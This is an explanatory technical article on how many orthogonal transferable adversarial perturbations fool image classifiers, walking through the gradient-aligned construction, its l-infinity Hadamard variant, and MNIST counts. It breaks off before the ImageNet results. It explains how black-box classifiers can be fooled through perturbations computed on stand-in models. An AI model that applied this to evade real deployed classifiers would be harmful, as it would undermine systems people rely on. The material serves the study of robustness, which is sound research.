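# How many dimensions transferable adversarial perturbations span in image classifiers

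## Adversarial perturbations, transfer between models and what is counted as a dimension

An image classifier is a program, usually a neural network, that takes an image and returns one label from a fixed list. An adversarial perturbation is a change to the image, of limited size, that makes the classifier return a wrong label. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, found such perturbations for networks that were otherwise very accurate, and on photographs the changes could be too small for a person to notice. They also found that perturbations often transfer, meaning that an image altered to fool one network also fools a second, even one with a different architecture or different training data. Transfer matters for security because an attacker who cannot inspect a classifier can train a stand-in, compute perturbations on it and submit the altered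 images to the real classifier.

Why transfer happens is less clear. One proposed explanation is that two models are more likely to share adversarial perturbations if each has many independent ones around an image. Testing this requires a way to count them. *The Space of Transferable Adversarial Examples* (Tramèr, Papernot and colleagues, 2017) introduced the first such method and counted about 25 for one pair of networks.

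### Budgets and norms

A classifier receives an image as a list of numbers, one per pixel if the image is greyscale and three per pixel if it is in colour. An image from MNIST, a standard collection of small handwritten digits, has 784 numbers, and one from CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs, has 3,072. An image is therefore a point in a space with as many dimensions as the image has numbers, and a perturbation r is an arrow from that point to a nearby one. The budget, ε, is the arrow's maximum length.

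Two measures of a perturbation's length are common. The ℓ2 norm is the Euclidean length, the square root of the sum of the squared changes. The ℓ∞ norm is the largest change to any one pixel value. The two can differ greatly. On a scale where black is 0 and white is 1, shifting all 784 pixel values of a digit image by 0.25 gives an ℓ∞ norm of 0.25 and an ℓ2 norm of 7 (0.25 times the square root of 784). Turning a single pixel from black to white gives 1 for both norms.

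Perturbation budgets are conventions that vary with the data. Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial examples in the physical world*, used an ℓ∞ budget of at most 16 on the usual 0–255 pixel scale, because people see changes of that size as slight noise if they notice them at all. Experimenters allow much larger changes to digits, which stay legible under heavy interference. A norm is also a crude measure of whether a picture still shows the same thing. In a lecture, *Adversarial Examples and Adversarial Training*, Goodfellow (2016) showed three perturbations that all had an ℓ2 norm of 3.96. One changed the true class of the image, one was random and left the class unchanged, and one made the image unrecognizable. He remarked that 3.96 is small and that 7 is typical. The MNIST counts of Tramèr, Papernot and colleagues use a generous ℓ2 budget of 5.

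### The one-step gradient attack

A classifier's loss, J(x, y), is a number that is low when the model gives the correct label y a high probability on image x, and high when it does not. Training lowers the loss by adjusting the model's weights. An attacker leaves the weights alone and raises the loss by adjusting the image. The guide for doing so is the loss gradient, g, which has one entry per pixel value: how fast the loss rises as that value increases. For a small perturbation,

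J(x + r, y) ≈ J(x, y) + r·g,

where r·g is the inner product of the two lists (multiply them entry by entry and add up).

Under an ℓ2 budget the inner product is largest when r points exactly along the gradient, so the attack is

x* = x + ε · g / ‖g‖₂.

Under an ℓ∞ budget each pixel value has its own allowance of ε, so the best choice spends all of it on every one, upwards where the gradient entry is positive and downwards where it is negative:

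x* = x + ε · sign(g).

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, derived the sign version, which needs only one gradient computation. They attributed its strength mostly to many small changes adding up. In a linear model with n inputs and weights of average size m, the sign perturbation shifts the output by ε·m·n, which grows with the number of pixels even though no pixel changes by more than ε. With ε = 0.25 on MNIST, the attack raised the error rate of a simple linear classifier to 99.9% and that of a deeper network to 89.4%.

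Each formula returns a single direction. An attacker only needs to raise the loss enough to change the label, not as much as possible. If the best perturbation moves the image well past the point where the label changes, then perturbations at some angle to it will also change the label. The question is then how many such perturbations there are and how far apart they point.

"Best" is also somewhat doubtful, because it rests on a straight-line approximation. Many modern networks are piecewise linear, meaning that input space divides into regions and the network is exactly linear inside each. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) found that an image and its sign-attack version lie in different regions, and that the line between them crosses more region boundaries than a line in a random direction. Tramèr, Kurakin and colleagues (2017), in *Ensemble Adversarial Training*,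 compared one-step perturbations with those from an attack that recomputes the gradient after each of many small steps. On Inception v3, a standard classifier for the ImageNet photograph collection, the average cosine of the angle between the two was 0.13, where 1 would mean the same direction and 0 a right angle. It fell to 0.02 for a version of the network trained on one-step adversarial examples. That version is a case of gradient masking, in which the local gradient is a poor guide for the attack although adversarial perturbations still exist nearby. The one-step attack still works on ordinary networks, but a count of directions derived from the gradient is a prediction, and each perturbation has to be tested on the model.

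### Measuring transfer

An attacker computes a perturbation on a source model and then tries it on a target model. The obvious measure of transfer is the target's error rate on the perturbed images. In *Ensemble Adversarial Training*, perturbations computed on Inception v4 gave Inception v3 an error rate of 43.8% over 10,000 random ImageNet images. This rate doesn't measure transfer alone, because Inception v3 misclassifies some of those images without any perturbation, and many of the perturbations did not fool Inception v4 itself, whose error rate was only 60.2%.

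Tramèr and colleagues therefore filter before they count. An image enters the tally only if the source model labels the original correctly, the target model does too, and the perturbation fools the source. The transfer rate is the share of these cases in which the perturbation also fools the target. Suppose both models get 900 of 1,000 images right, the perturbations fool the source on 600 of those, and 420 of the 600 fool the target as well. The transfer rate is 70%, whatever happens on the other 400 images. (The appendix that defines the measure describes it as the target's "accuracy" on these images. The accompanying results only make sense if it means the share the target gets wrong.)

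The filter comes from Kurakin and colleagues, who used it to test whether adversarial images still fooled the same classifier after being printed and photographed. Their version also required the classifier to be at least 80% confident in its wrong answer. The effect of filtering depended on the attack. With the one-step sign attack at ε = 16, the classifier mislabelled about 64% of photographs of randomly chosen images and about 95% of photographs of filtered ones. With a many-step attack, filtering lowered the share from 51% to 40%, perhaps because that attack reaches high confidence through fine adjustments that a camera destroys. A filtered rate therefore isolates what survives the move from one setting to another, but it describes only a selected set of images.

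How well perturbations transfer between two networks also depends on which network they were computed on. Goodfellow and colleagues trained one MNIST network normally and another on adversarial examples. The adversarially trained network misclassified 19.6% of the examples perturbed using the normal network, while the normal network misclassified 40.9% of those perturbed using the adversarially trained one.

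### What was known before 2017

At first it was unclear whether adversarial examples filled regions whose dimensions could be counted. Szegedy and colleagues had suggested that they might be extremely improbable and yet dense, "much like the rational numbers", so that one lies beside almost every image. *A Boundary Tilting Persepective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples* (2016) illustrated this with a classifier that sorts numbers into positive and negative but gets every rational number wrong. A number drawn at random is practically never rational, so the classifier looks perfect, yet there is a mistake arbitrarily close to every input. If networks behaved like this, adversarial examples would be everywhere but occupy no volume. However, nobody had explained how training would produce such a classifier. Goodfellow and colleagues also argued that the hypothesis would leave transfer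 unexplained, since it gives no reason to expect two models to err at the same isolated points.

Their own evidence suggested large connected regions. They moved an MNIST image of a 4 steadily along the sign direction and recorded the network's score for each digit. The scores changed almost linearly, and the labels stayed wrong over a wide range of ε. This experiment followed a single line, so it covered only one dimension. For the claim that the region is at least two-dimensional, Tramèr and colleagues cite a 2016 book chapter by David Warde-Farley and Goodfellow. In a lecture the same year, Goodfellow showed maps of cross-sections through input space, some along adversarial directions and some along random ones, with the caption "Adversarial examples are not noise".

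The other accepted finding was that adversarial inputs fill a negligible part of input space. This seems to conflict with a remark by Goodfellow and colleagues that most of the space consists of adversarial and "rubbish" inputs, but the two claims apply at different distances from real images. Far from any real image, networks give confident labels to nonsense. One MNIST network assigned a digit, with probability above one half, to 98% of images of pure random noise. Close to a real image, within the perturbation budget, errors are rare and a random perturbation almost never finds one. High-dimensional geometry explains much of this. In 784 dimensions, a random direction typically has a cosine of about 1/28 with the gradient, so random noise has roughly 1/28 of the first-order effect of a gradient step of the same length.

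### A cone, though the literature says subspace

Goodfellow and colleagues wrote that a perturbation need only have a positive inner product with the gradient, given a large enough ε. Tramèr and colleagues made the condition exact. Let γ be the rise in loss that changes the label. To first order, a perturbation r succeeds if

r·g ≥ γ, with ‖r‖₂ ≤ ε.

For perturbations that use the whole budget, this condition requires the cosine of the angle between r and the gradient g to be at least γ / (ε‖g‖₂). The successful directions are therefore all those within a fixed angle of the gradient, and they form a cone with its tip at the image.

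Most papers speak of an "adversarial subspace" instead, and the difference is more than pedantry. A subspace, such as a line or plane through the origin, contains zero, and along with any arrow it contains the reverse of that arrow. The zero perturbation changes nothing, and the reverse of an adversarial perturbation lowers the loss, to first order, by as much as the original raised it. Or take two perpendicular perturbations r₁ and r₂ that each raise the loss by γ. Their sum, scaled back to the budget, raises it by about 1.4γ. Their difference leaves it where it was. All of these lie in one plane, and only part of the plane is adversarial. (In a real, curved network the reverse direction may happen to cross some other boundary. Nothing guarantees it.)

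Even a very thin cone in 784 dimensions extends a little way into every one of them, so the adversarial region, taken literally, always has 784 dimensions. That number isn't useful for comparing models, which differ in how wide the cone is. Counting the orthogonal (mutually perpendicular) directions that fit inside the cone measures its width. Two fit only when the cone's edge is at least 45 degrees from its axis, and three need about 55 degrees.

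### Three quantities under one name

Tramèr, Papernot and colleagues define dimension as the number of orthogonal perturbations that each fool the classifier on a single image. If 25 orthogonal changes to one picture of a 7 each make the network misread it, the dimension for that picture is at least 25. Another picture has its own gradient, and its perturbations may be unrelated to the first set.

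Other work looks for a single set of directions that applies to many images. The simplest case is a universal perturbation, which *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (Wiyatno, Xu and colleagues, 2019) describes as one transform that confuses the model for all or most inputs. More generally, an attacker might fix ten patterns in advance and fool the classifier on most images by adding some mixture of them. The dimension is then ten, and it is a property of the model and the data set together. "Subspace" is the right word here because the attacker may add or subtract each pattern as needed for each image.

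"Dimension" has another meaning in *How Many Dimensions Are Required To Find an Adversarial Example* (2023), which examines attacks that can alter the input only within a subspace of limited size. For example, an attacker might receive d random patterns and have to build every perturbation from them. The attack almost surely fails with one pattern and is unrestricted with as many patterns as pixels. The dimension is the value of d between these extremes at which success becomes likely. A small value indicates a vulnerable model, whereas in a count of orthogonal perturbations a large value does.

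The three ways of counting dimensions give different results for a linear classifier with two classes. Its boundary is flat, so the gradient lies along the same line for every image. That one dimension is enough to fool the classifier on every image, provided the perturbation budget is large enough to reach the boundary. As the budget increases further, the number of shared dimensions needed stays at one, the number of orthogonal adversarial perturbations at each image rises, and the dimension of the random subspace an attacker needs falls.

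## Orthogonal directions built around the loss gradient

For a linear classifier with two classes, the number of orthogonal adversarial perturbations at an image depends only on the perturbation budget and the image's distance from the decision boundary. Tramèr and colleagues derived this number, then applied the same calculation to neural networks by treating the loss near each image as linear. Their method, the gradient aligned adversarial subspace (GAAS), uses a single loss gradient to produce a set of perpendicular perturbations, all at the same angle to that gradient. The experimenter then tests each one on the network.

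### The counting problem

To first order, a perturbation within the budget succeeds if it raises the loss by at least γ, the amount that changes the label. The task is to find the largest possible set of perturbations r₁, r₂, …, r_k such that

- rᵢ·rⱼ = 0 whenever i and j differ,
- ‖rᵢ‖₂ ≤ ε for every i,
- rᵢ·g ≥ γ for every i.

The problem now depends on the network only through its gradient g and the threshold γ. The remaining geometric problem is to find how many mutually perpendicular vectors fit inside a cone of a given width around g.

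It helps to measure the arrows in units of the budget, so that each has length at most 1. Define

α = γ / (ε‖g‖₂).

This is the cosine at the edge of the adversarial cone. If α is greater than 1, no perturbation within the budget works. Otherwise, by Lemma 1 of the paper, the largest possible number of perpendicular arrows in d dimensions is

k = min(⌊1/α²⌋, d),

where the half-brackets mean rounding down. For MNIST, d is 784. The proof has two halves, one showing that no larger set exists and one constructing a set of this size.

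### Why no more than 1/α² directions fit

Any k orthogonal vectors that meet the conditions can be scaled up to unit vectors u₁, …, u_k. Scaling up does not reduce a vector's inner product with the gradient, so g·uᵢ is still at least α‖g‖₂.

Perpendicular arrows of length 1 can serve as the axes of a coordinate system, and g·uᵢ is then the gradient's coordinate along axis i. By Pythagoras's theorem, the squares of all d coordinates of the gradient add up to ‖g‖₂². The squares of just k of them cannot add up to more:

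‖g‖₂² ≥ (g·u₁)² + … + (g·u_k)² ≥ k·α²·‖g‖₂².

Dividing both ends by ‖g‖₂² gives k ≤ 1/α². Each direction in the set accounts for at least a fraction α² of the gradient's squared length, so there can be at most 1/α² of them. The other limit, k ≤ d, holds because a d-dimensional space has at most d mutually orthogonal directions.

### A rotation that reaches the limit

For k = 3, the directions are like the three edges that rise from the bottom corner of a cube balanced on that corner, with the gradient pointing straight up. The edges are perpendicular to one another, and each is about 55 degrees from the gradient.

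The general construction does this in k dimensions. Let e₁, …, e_k be unit vectors along the first k coordinate axes, and let z be the unit vector with 1/√k in each of its first k entries and zeros elsewhere. The cosine between z and each of the k axes is 1/√k. Some rotation Q turns the gradient g to point along z, so that Qg = ‖g‖₂·z. Tramèr and colleagues build Q by rotating the gradient onto the first axis and then rotating the first axis onto z.

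Now apply the rotation backwards to the axes, which gives rᵢ = Qᵀeᵢ. Rotations preserve lengths and angles, so these arrows still have length 1 and are still perpendicular. Their inner products with the gradient are

g·rᵢ = (Qg)·eᵢ = ‖g‖₂/√k ≥ α‖g‖₂.

The last step holds because k is at most 1/α². Multiplying every vector by ε gives k perpendicular perturbations, each of which uses the whole budget and raises the loss, to first order, by at least γ.

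Adding up all k perturbations and dividing by √k gives the ordinary gradient attack's step of length ε. But each perturbation aligns less with the gradient as k grows. With k = 25, each has a cosine of 0.2 with the gradient, an angle of about 78 degrees, so a perturbation of length 5 has a component of length 1 along the gradient and one of length 4.9 perpendicular to it.

Under the linear approximation, the sideways components can point in any directions that keep the perturbations perpendicular to one another. Rotating the whole set around the gradient therefore gives another set that is just as good. GAAS builds 25 candidates around one special direction, the gradient, rather than searching the network for 25 special directions. Experiments are needed to determine how many of the candidates fool the network.

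### The count as a ratio of two lengths

Putting the definition of α into the lemma gives, up to the limit of d,

k = ⌊ε²‖g‖₂² / γ²⌋.

The number of directions is proportional to ε² and inversely proportional to γ², so a larger budget ε allows more directions and a higher threshold γ allows fewer. Tramèr and colleagues' verbal explanation swaps the two quantities and omits the squares, describing the count as proportional to γ and inversely proportional to ε.

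The formula becomes simpler if the boundary is flat. Let D be the boundary distance, meaning how far the image has to move along the gradient before the label changes. For a linear loss, this movement raises the loss by D‖g‖₂, so γ = D‖g‖₂. The size of the gradient then cancels:

k = ⌊(ε/D)²⌋.

When ε = 5 and D = 1, GAAS gives 25 perturbations. In suitably rotated coordinates, the unit vector along the gradient has 1/5 in each of 25 coordinates and zero in the other 759. Each rotated coordinate is a pattern across many pixels. Each GAAS perturbation changes one of those 25 coordinates by 5 and leaves the rest unchanged, so it moves the image 5 × 1/5 = 1 towards the boundary, exactly enough to reach it. With 26 directions equally aligned with the gradient, each perturbation would move the image only 5/√26, or 0.98, towards the boundary, and none would reach it.

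The squares make the count very sensitive to both lengths, as the flat-boundary formula shows for a few values:

| Boundary distance D | Directions at ε = 2.5 | Directions at ε = 5 | Directions at ε = 7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 25 | 100 | 196 |
| 0.75 | 11 | 44 | 87 |
| 1 | 6 | 25 | 49 |
| 1.64 | 2 | 9 | 18 |
| 2.5 | 1 | 4 | 7 |

A number of dimensions therefore means little without the perturbation budget. For the same network and digit image, a maximum norm of 7 gives about twice as many directions as a maximum of 5.

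### Trying several thresholds

For a real network, the experimenter doesn't know which γ corresponds to a change of label. Tramèr and colleagues therefore try several values, each of which gives a set of a different size, and keep the set with the most perturbations that make the network misclassify the input.

Because the method searches over γ, only the gradient's direction matters, not its size. Changing γ just changes k. This helps because a network that is very confident in the correct label can have a tiny gradient, whose length is a poor guide to how far away the decision boundary is.

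Because of the search, the reported dimension is also a count of successful perturbations. If all the perturbations in a set of 30 work, but only 40 in a set of 60 do, the method records 40 for that image. This is stronger evidence than the lemma alone, since the method tests each of the 40 on the network. The count is a lower bound on the number of orthogonal adversarial directions, although clipping pixels to their valid range tilts the perturbations so that they are no longer exactly perpendicular, as Paiton, Schultheiss and colleagues (2026) pointed out in *The geometry of neural network decision boundaries*. It isn't an upper bound, because the lemma limits the count only for a linear loss, and a curved boundary may be within reach in further directions that GAAS never tries.

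### Counts for two pairs of MNIST networks

The main experiment used two fully connected networks, in which every unit takes input from all the units in the layer before. The source model had two hidden layers (layers between the input and the output) and the target model had four. A second experiment used two convolutional networks, which slide small filters across the image and are the more usual design for pictures. The reported budget is an ℓ2 norm of 5. Tramèr and colleagues obtained these averages per image:

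| | Fully connected pair | Convolutional pair |
|---|---|---|
| Orthogonal perturbations that fool the source | 44.28 | 15.18 |
| Those that also fool the target | 24.87 | 2.24 |
| Transfer rate of a single direction | 94% | 69% |
| Random samples from the span that fool the source | 99% | 80% |
| Random samples from the span that fool the target | 89% | 63% |

The number of successful directions varied widely around these averages. With the fully connected source, it exceeded 200 for the most vulnerable images. GAAS also found many more directions on this pair than the two alternative search methods in the same paper, which each averaged fewer than three.

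In the fully connected pair, about 56% of the successful directions transfer (24.87 out of 44.28), compared with only about 15% in the convolutional pair. Both shares are well below the transfer rate for a single direction, probably because of how GAAS constructs the directions. A plain gradient step of length 5 usually goes well past the source model's boundary. GAAS uses that extra distance to fit in as many directions as it can, which leaves each perturbation barely past the boundary. The perturbation then fails to transfer if the target model's boundary is slightly further out.

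The search picks γ by counting successes only on the source network, so 24.87 may not be the largest number of directions that fool both networks. A smaller set would put each perturbation closer to the gradient and further past the boundary, and more of its members might transfer. The experiment doesn't settle whether they would.

The lower counts for the convolutional pair could mean that its boundaries are further away. A flat boundary would have to lie within about 1.29 of the image to allow 15 directions at this budget, compared with 0.75 for 44. Another possibility is that the straight-line approximation works less well for convolutional networks. There is some evidence for this in *Ensemble Adversarial Training*, where Tramèr and colleagues compared the loss after a one-step attack on MNIST networks with the loss after a strong attack that takes many steps. The one-step attack reached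 49% of the stronger attack's loss on a fully connected network with four hidden layers, but only 17% to 25% on convolutional ones. They describe the fully connected network as "very close to linear". That seems generous for a network on which the linear attack gets halfway, but the ordering fits the GAAS counts. (Their comparison used an ℓ∞ budget, so it is only indirect evidence about ℓ2 perturbations.)

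### Does a count of 44 fit the measured distance?

The flat-boundary formula provides a check on these numbers. In a separate experiment, Tramèr and colleagues moved MNIST images along the gradient in steps of 0.05 until the label changed. The average distance was 1.64 for an undefended network. With ε = 5, a flat boundary at that distance allows 9 directions, since (5/1.64)² ≈ 9.3. The reported average number of directions is almost five times as large.

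Some of the gap may come from comparing different networks. The distance seems to be for the network with four hidden layers, while the count used a source model with two. However, a flat boundary would have to be 0.75 away to allow 44 directions, which is less than half the measured distance. The paper gives no boundary distance for the smaller network, so this explanation is possible but unsupported.

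Averaging also affects the count, which depends on the inverse square of the distance, so images very near a boundary contribute disproportionately. If a fifth of the images lie at 0.4 from the boundary and the rest at 1.95, the average distance is 1.64, but the counts are 156 and 6, with an average of 36. A more ordinary spread has a much smaller effect. Distances spread evenly between 0.82 and 2.46 give an average count of about 12. The images with over 200 directions suggest a long tail, since a flat boundary would have to be within 0.35 to allow so many. It is unclear how much of the average comes from that tail.

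A digit classifier also has ten classes, so an image of a 7 has nine possible wrong labels, each with its own boundary. A GAAS perturbation that falls short of the nearest boundary might cross another. This probably doesn't add many directions if the sideways components point at random. In 784 dimensions, a random step of length 4.9 moves the image only about 0.18 towards any particular boundary, so it helps only where the perturbation was already close to succeeding.

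Curvature could have a larger effect on the count. After a sideways movement of nearly 5, the image is far from the point where the experimenter measured the gradient, and the boundary there may be nearer or further than the straight-line approximation predicts. Paiton and colleagues measured the curvature of decision boundaries in networks trained on CIFAR-10. At every boundary point they examined, the boundary bent towards the image in some directions and away from it in others. For normally trained networks, it bent away on average, which would reduce the count. However, GAAS tries several sets of directions and keeps the one with the most successes, so it can favour sets for which the boundary bends towards the image.

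Their MNIST results give a more direct reason to doubt that there is a single flat boundary. They searched for the nearest boundary point, then repeated the search using only directions perpendicular to those already found. If there were one flat boundary, the first search would find the direction straight toward it, and no perpendicular direction would reach it. Yet perturbations of length 4 along the fifth perpendicular direction still cut the accuracy of a normally trained network from 98.6% to 15%. Directions that the flat model rules out therefore do fool the network, so a count above 9 isn't surprising. Still, they found fewer than 30 directions for more than 95% of 500 test images. They thought the search was harder on MNIST because most pixels are already close to pure black or pure white, so their lower number doesn't show that 44 is too high.

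None of these explanations is backed by a measurement on the network that produced the 44. The discrepancy doesn't undermine the counts as records of successful attacks, but it does mean that one can't derive the counts from the average boundary distance or infer that distance from the counts.

### Random samples from the span

Tramèr and colleagues also tested whether combinations of the directions they had found are adversarial. They drew random perturbations of length 5 from the span of each set of directions (all their linear combinations). In the fully connected pair, these perturbations fooled the source model 99% of the time and the target model 89% of the time. The researchers concluded that the perturbations span a dense subspace of adversarial inputs.

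A linear loss would not behave this way throughout the span. Take a mixture a₁r₁ + … + a_kr_k, with weights whose squares add up to 1 so that the mixture has length ε. If each rᵢ raises the loss by γ, the mixture raises it by

(a₁ + … + a_k)·γ.

When all the weights are zero or positive, their sum is at least 1 and the mixture succeeds. Negative weights reduce the sum, so only non-negative mixtures are certain to work for every set of this kind. Half of the directions drawn uniformly from the whole span lower the loss. For a set as large as the linear limit allows, only about 16% raise it by the required γ.

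A 99% success rate therefore requires either a different way of drawing samples or a network that is far from linear. These explanations would have quite different implications, but the paper does not describe how the weights were chosen.

With non-negative weights, 99% is roughly what the linear approximation predicts, but the test is then much easier than it looks. The mixture's sideways components largely cancel, while its components along the gradient add up. If each weight is a random number between 0 and 1, before rescaling the mixture to length 5, a typical mixture from a large set has a cosine of about 0.87 with the gradient. For a set of 44, each ingredient has a cosine of only 0.15. Most samples would be close to a plain gradient step, near the middle of the cone, and would reveal little about its edges. The results on the target models are at least compatible with this. The samples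 fool the fully connected target 89% of the time, and a single direction transfers in 94% of cases. For the convolutional pair the figures are 63% and 69%. (These aren't quite the same measure, since the transfer rate covers only perturbations that have already fooled the source.)

The result would be more surprising if the weights were equally likely to be positive or negative, because the network would then err in nearly every direction within the span, including directions opposite to the gradient. Paiton and colleagues did sample this way, in subspaces from their own search. They drew the weights from a normal distribution and looked for a boundary along each sampled direction. For an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network, at least 60% of the directions reached a boundary before any pixel left its valid range. A single flat boundary can be reached in only half of all directions, so some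 of these images must have boundaries on more than one side. On MNIST, however, the boundary of the normally trained network lay outside the valid range 90% of the time, even in subspaces of only six dimensions, which is far from 99% success. The two experiments treat out-of-range pixels differently, so the comparison isn't exact, but it makes non-negative sampling the more likely explanation.

For a linear loss, the adversarial region is still connected, as Tramèr and colleagues claimed. Mixing any two perturbations in the set with non-negative weights can gradually change one into the other, and every step is adversarial. The region also extends into many perpendicular directions, but it needn't fill the subspace they span.

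### What "about 25 dimensions" means

The figure of 25 is rounded from 24.87, the result for the fully connected pair. For an average MNIST image, the search found about 25 perpendicular changes of length 5, each of which made both networks err. This doesn't mean that all transferable perturbations lie in a 25-dimensional space, since the cone around the gradient extends into all 784 dimensions. The figure also doesn't measure what fraction of the source model's adversarial region is adversarial for the target, because the search optimised only for the source.

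The figure of 25 also comes from one source model, one target model and one perturbation budget. The convolutional pair in the same paper shared 2.24 directions, about a tenth as many. Either number is reasonable to cite as an example, but the experiments don't show that 25 is typical for image classifiers.

Later papers have used the method to compare models, which avoids some of the difficulty with absolute numbers. *Improving Adversarial Robustness of Ensembles with Diversity Training* (2019) applied the ℓ∞ version to groups of networks that classify images jointly, using sets of 4, 25, 36 and 64 directions. Groups trained to have differing gradients had fewer successful directions than ordinary groups, which the paper interpreted as evidence that this training shrinks the adversarial subspace. Under the flat-boundary formula, though, the count also falls if training moves the boundary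 further away, so a lower count could reflect a general gain in robustness rather than a change in how the gradients line up.

*PubDef* (2023) also examined an adversarial subspace but measured something different. It applied principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which a set of points varies most, to all 264 adversarial versions of one test image that its transfer attacks had produced. About 15 dimensions accounted for 90% of the variance, for both ℓ2 and ℓ∞ attacks. The closeness of 15 to 25 is a coincidence, because the principal components describe only how the results of these particular attacks vary. If every attack returned nearly the same perturbation, the analysis would find very few dimensions however wide the adversarial cone was.

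Later papers describe the original finding in more general terms. In their 2019 review, Wiyatno and colleagues report that GAAS found many orthogonal directions and that a large percentage of them transferred. This fits the fully connected pair, where 56% transferred, but not the convolutional pair, where 15% did. *Quantifying the Risk of Transferred Black Box Attacks* (Cox and Bunzel, 2025) cites a subspace of about 25 dimensions as a finding about transferable adversarial examples, without mentioning MNIST, the budget or the type of network. Cox and Bunzel use it to argue that an organisation probably can't test a classifier against every attack that might transfer to it, because there are too many overlapping subspaces to find. They also give other reasons, including the number of stand-in models an attacker could train. But the similarity thresholds they suggest for choosing test models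 come from convolutional networks, for which the more relevant count in the 2017 paper is 2.24.

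## The same construction with a limit on each pixel, tested on ImageNet

The MNIST counts used an ℓ2 budget, but attacks on ImageNet classifiers usually use an ℓ∞ budget, which limits the change to each pixel value. Tramèr and colleagues called an ℓ∞ version of their construction "a nice open problem". They solved it with Alexey Kurakin in an appendix to *Ensemble Adversarial Training* and then counted directions for three ImageNet networks.

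### Why a rotation breaks the limit

The ℓ2 construction rotates a set of perpendicular axes until they all make the same angle with the gradient. Rotation preserves Euclidean length but can change the largest entry. For example, rotating (1, 1) by 45 degrees gives (0, 1.41), which exceeds a limit of 1 per entry.

For images the excess can be much larger. Suppose the gradient is spread over many pixels, and the method uses the simplest rotations, which turn only the plane containing the two directions being aligned. With k = 25 and an ℓ2 budget of 5, 24 of the 25 perturbations then each change a single pixel by about 4.8. Shrinking one of them until its largest change is 0.25 leaves about a twentieth of its length and of its first-order effect on the loss.

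A perturbation that uses the full ℓ∞ budget is ε times a pattern of plus and minus ones, with one entry per pixel value. The sign attack uses the pattern v = sign(g). The problem is to find k orthogonal patterns that all align with v as closely as possible.

### How closely k patterns can follow the signed gradient

The inner product of two patterns is the number of pixels where they agree minus the number where they disagree, so two patterns are orthogonal when they agree on half the pixels. Let α be the inner product of a pattern with v, divided by d, the number of pixel values. A pattern with α = 1 is the sign attack, and one with α = 0.5 agrees with it on three quarters of the pixels.

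Lemma 6 in the appendix puts a ceiling on α. Every pattern has Euclidean length √d, so dividing k orthogonal patterns r₁, …, r_k by √d turns them into perpendicular arrows of length 1. By Pythagoras's theorem, as in Lemma 1,

d = ‖v‖₂² ≥ (v·r₁)²/d + … + (v·r_k)²/d ≥ k·α²·d.

Hence α ≤ 1/√k. Using less than the full allowance at some pixels does not help, because the same inequality holds for shorter vectors.

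Tramèr and colleagues first describe a simple construction that falls short of this ceiling. They split the signed gradient into k chunks of d/k pixels, and each perturbation copies the signed gradient in one chunk and is zero elsewhere. No two perturbations change the same pixel, so they are all orthogonal. But each has an inner product of only d/k with the signed gradient, a factor of √k below the ceiling of d/√k, because it leaves most of the pixels unchanged.

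Under an ℓ2 limit, one could make up for the loss by enlarging the changes inside each chunk by a factor of √k. An ℓ∞ limit prevents this because those pixels have already changed by the maximum allowed.

### Regular Hadamard matrices

To reach the ceiling, all k perturbations have to use all the pixels and still be orthogonal. A regular Hadamard matrix provides suitable patterns. It is a k-by-k table of plus and minus ones in which any two rows are orthogonal and every row adds up to √k. For k = 4, one such matrix is

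| | | | |
|---|---|---|---|
| + | + | + | − |
| + | + | − | + |
| + | − | + | + |
| − | + | + | + |

Each row adds up to 2, the square root of 4, and any two rows agree in two places and disagree in two.

The construction in Lemma 7 repeats each row until it is as long as the image, then multiplies it entry by entry by the signed gradient. A plus in the row keeps the sign attack's change at that pixel, and a minus reverses it. The patterns stay orthogonal because multiplying two of them by the same signs doesn't change where they agree.

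Take an image with eight pixel values and the gradient

g = (3, −1, 2, −2, 1, 4, −2, 1).

The sign attack raises the loss, to first order, by ε times the sum of the absolute values, which is 16ε. Repeating each row of the matrix twice and multiplying by the signs of g gives four perturbations:

| Matrix row, repeated twice | Perturbation, in units of ε | Rise in loss |
|---|---|---|
| + + + − + + + − | (1, −1, 1, 1, 1, 1, −1, −1) | 10ε |
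| + + − + + + − + | (1, −1, −1, −1, 1, 1, 1, 1) | 8ε |
| + − + + + − + + | (1, 1, 1, −1, 1, −1, −1, 1) | 6ε |
| − + + + − + + + | (−1, −1, 1, −1, −1, 1, −1, 1) | 8ε |

Each perturbation matches the sign attack at six pixels and reverses it at two, so its inner product with the signed gradient is 4, which equals the upper bound of 8/√4. The average rise in loss is 8ε, half that of the full attack. Splitting the same gradient into four chunks of two pixels gives rises of 4ε, 4ε, 5ε and 3ε, which average 4ε, half the average for the Hadamard patterns.

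The third perturbation does worst because it reverses the sign of the change at the pixel with the largest gradient entry. Tramèr and colleagues shuffle the pixels at random before applying the patterns so that the same rows are not always favoured. The expected rise for every perturbation is then ε‖g‖₁/√k, where ‖g‖₁ is the sum of the absolute gradient entries. An ImageNet photograph has hundreds of thousands of pixel values, so the actual rises should usually be close to this figure.

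### What each direction gives up

Regular Hadamard matrices exist only for certain sizes k. The row sum √k is a whole number, so k must be a perfect square, and orthogonal rows agree in exactly half their entries, so k must also be even. This leaves sizes of the form 4u² for whole numbers u. Mathematicians don't know whether every such size works, but Tramèr and colleagues had matrices for 4, 16, 36, 64 and 100, and stopped there.

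| Directions k | Share of the sign attack's first-order gain | Pixels that move as in the sign attack | Share of the gain with chunks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 50% | 75% | 25% |
| 16 | 25% | 62.5% | 6.3% |
| 36 | 17% | 58% | 2.8% |
| 64 | 12.5% | 56% | 1.6% |
| 100 | 10% | 55% | 1% |

At k = 100, each perturbation moves 45% of the pixels in the opposite direction to the sign attack and increases the loss a tenth as much. For a linear loss, it succeeds only if the sign attack would succeed with a tenth of the per-pixel limit ε. In general, if D is the smallest ε at which the sign attack changes the label, a linear loss allows about (ε/D)² directions. This is the same formula as for ℓ2, with distance measured differently.

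The appendix proves that the construction is optimal for agreement with the signed gradient, which is slightly different from being optimal for raising the loss. Suppose k is 4 and nearly all of the gradient's weight is on one pixel. Three of the patterns would match the sign attack at that pixel and raise the loss almost as much as the full attack, while the fourth would lower it by about as much. Reversing the fourth pattern would make it raise the loss too, and the patterns would still be at right angles to each other. Real gradients are much less concentrated, so this probably matters little for photographs, but the count is a lower bound even when the loss is linear.

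### Counts for three versions of Inception v3

For the test on ImageNet, Tramèr and colleagues took 500 images that the networks classified correctly and searched for up to 100 orthogonal perturbations of each, with ε set to 4, 10 and 16 out of 256 brightness levels. They compared three versions of Inception v3:

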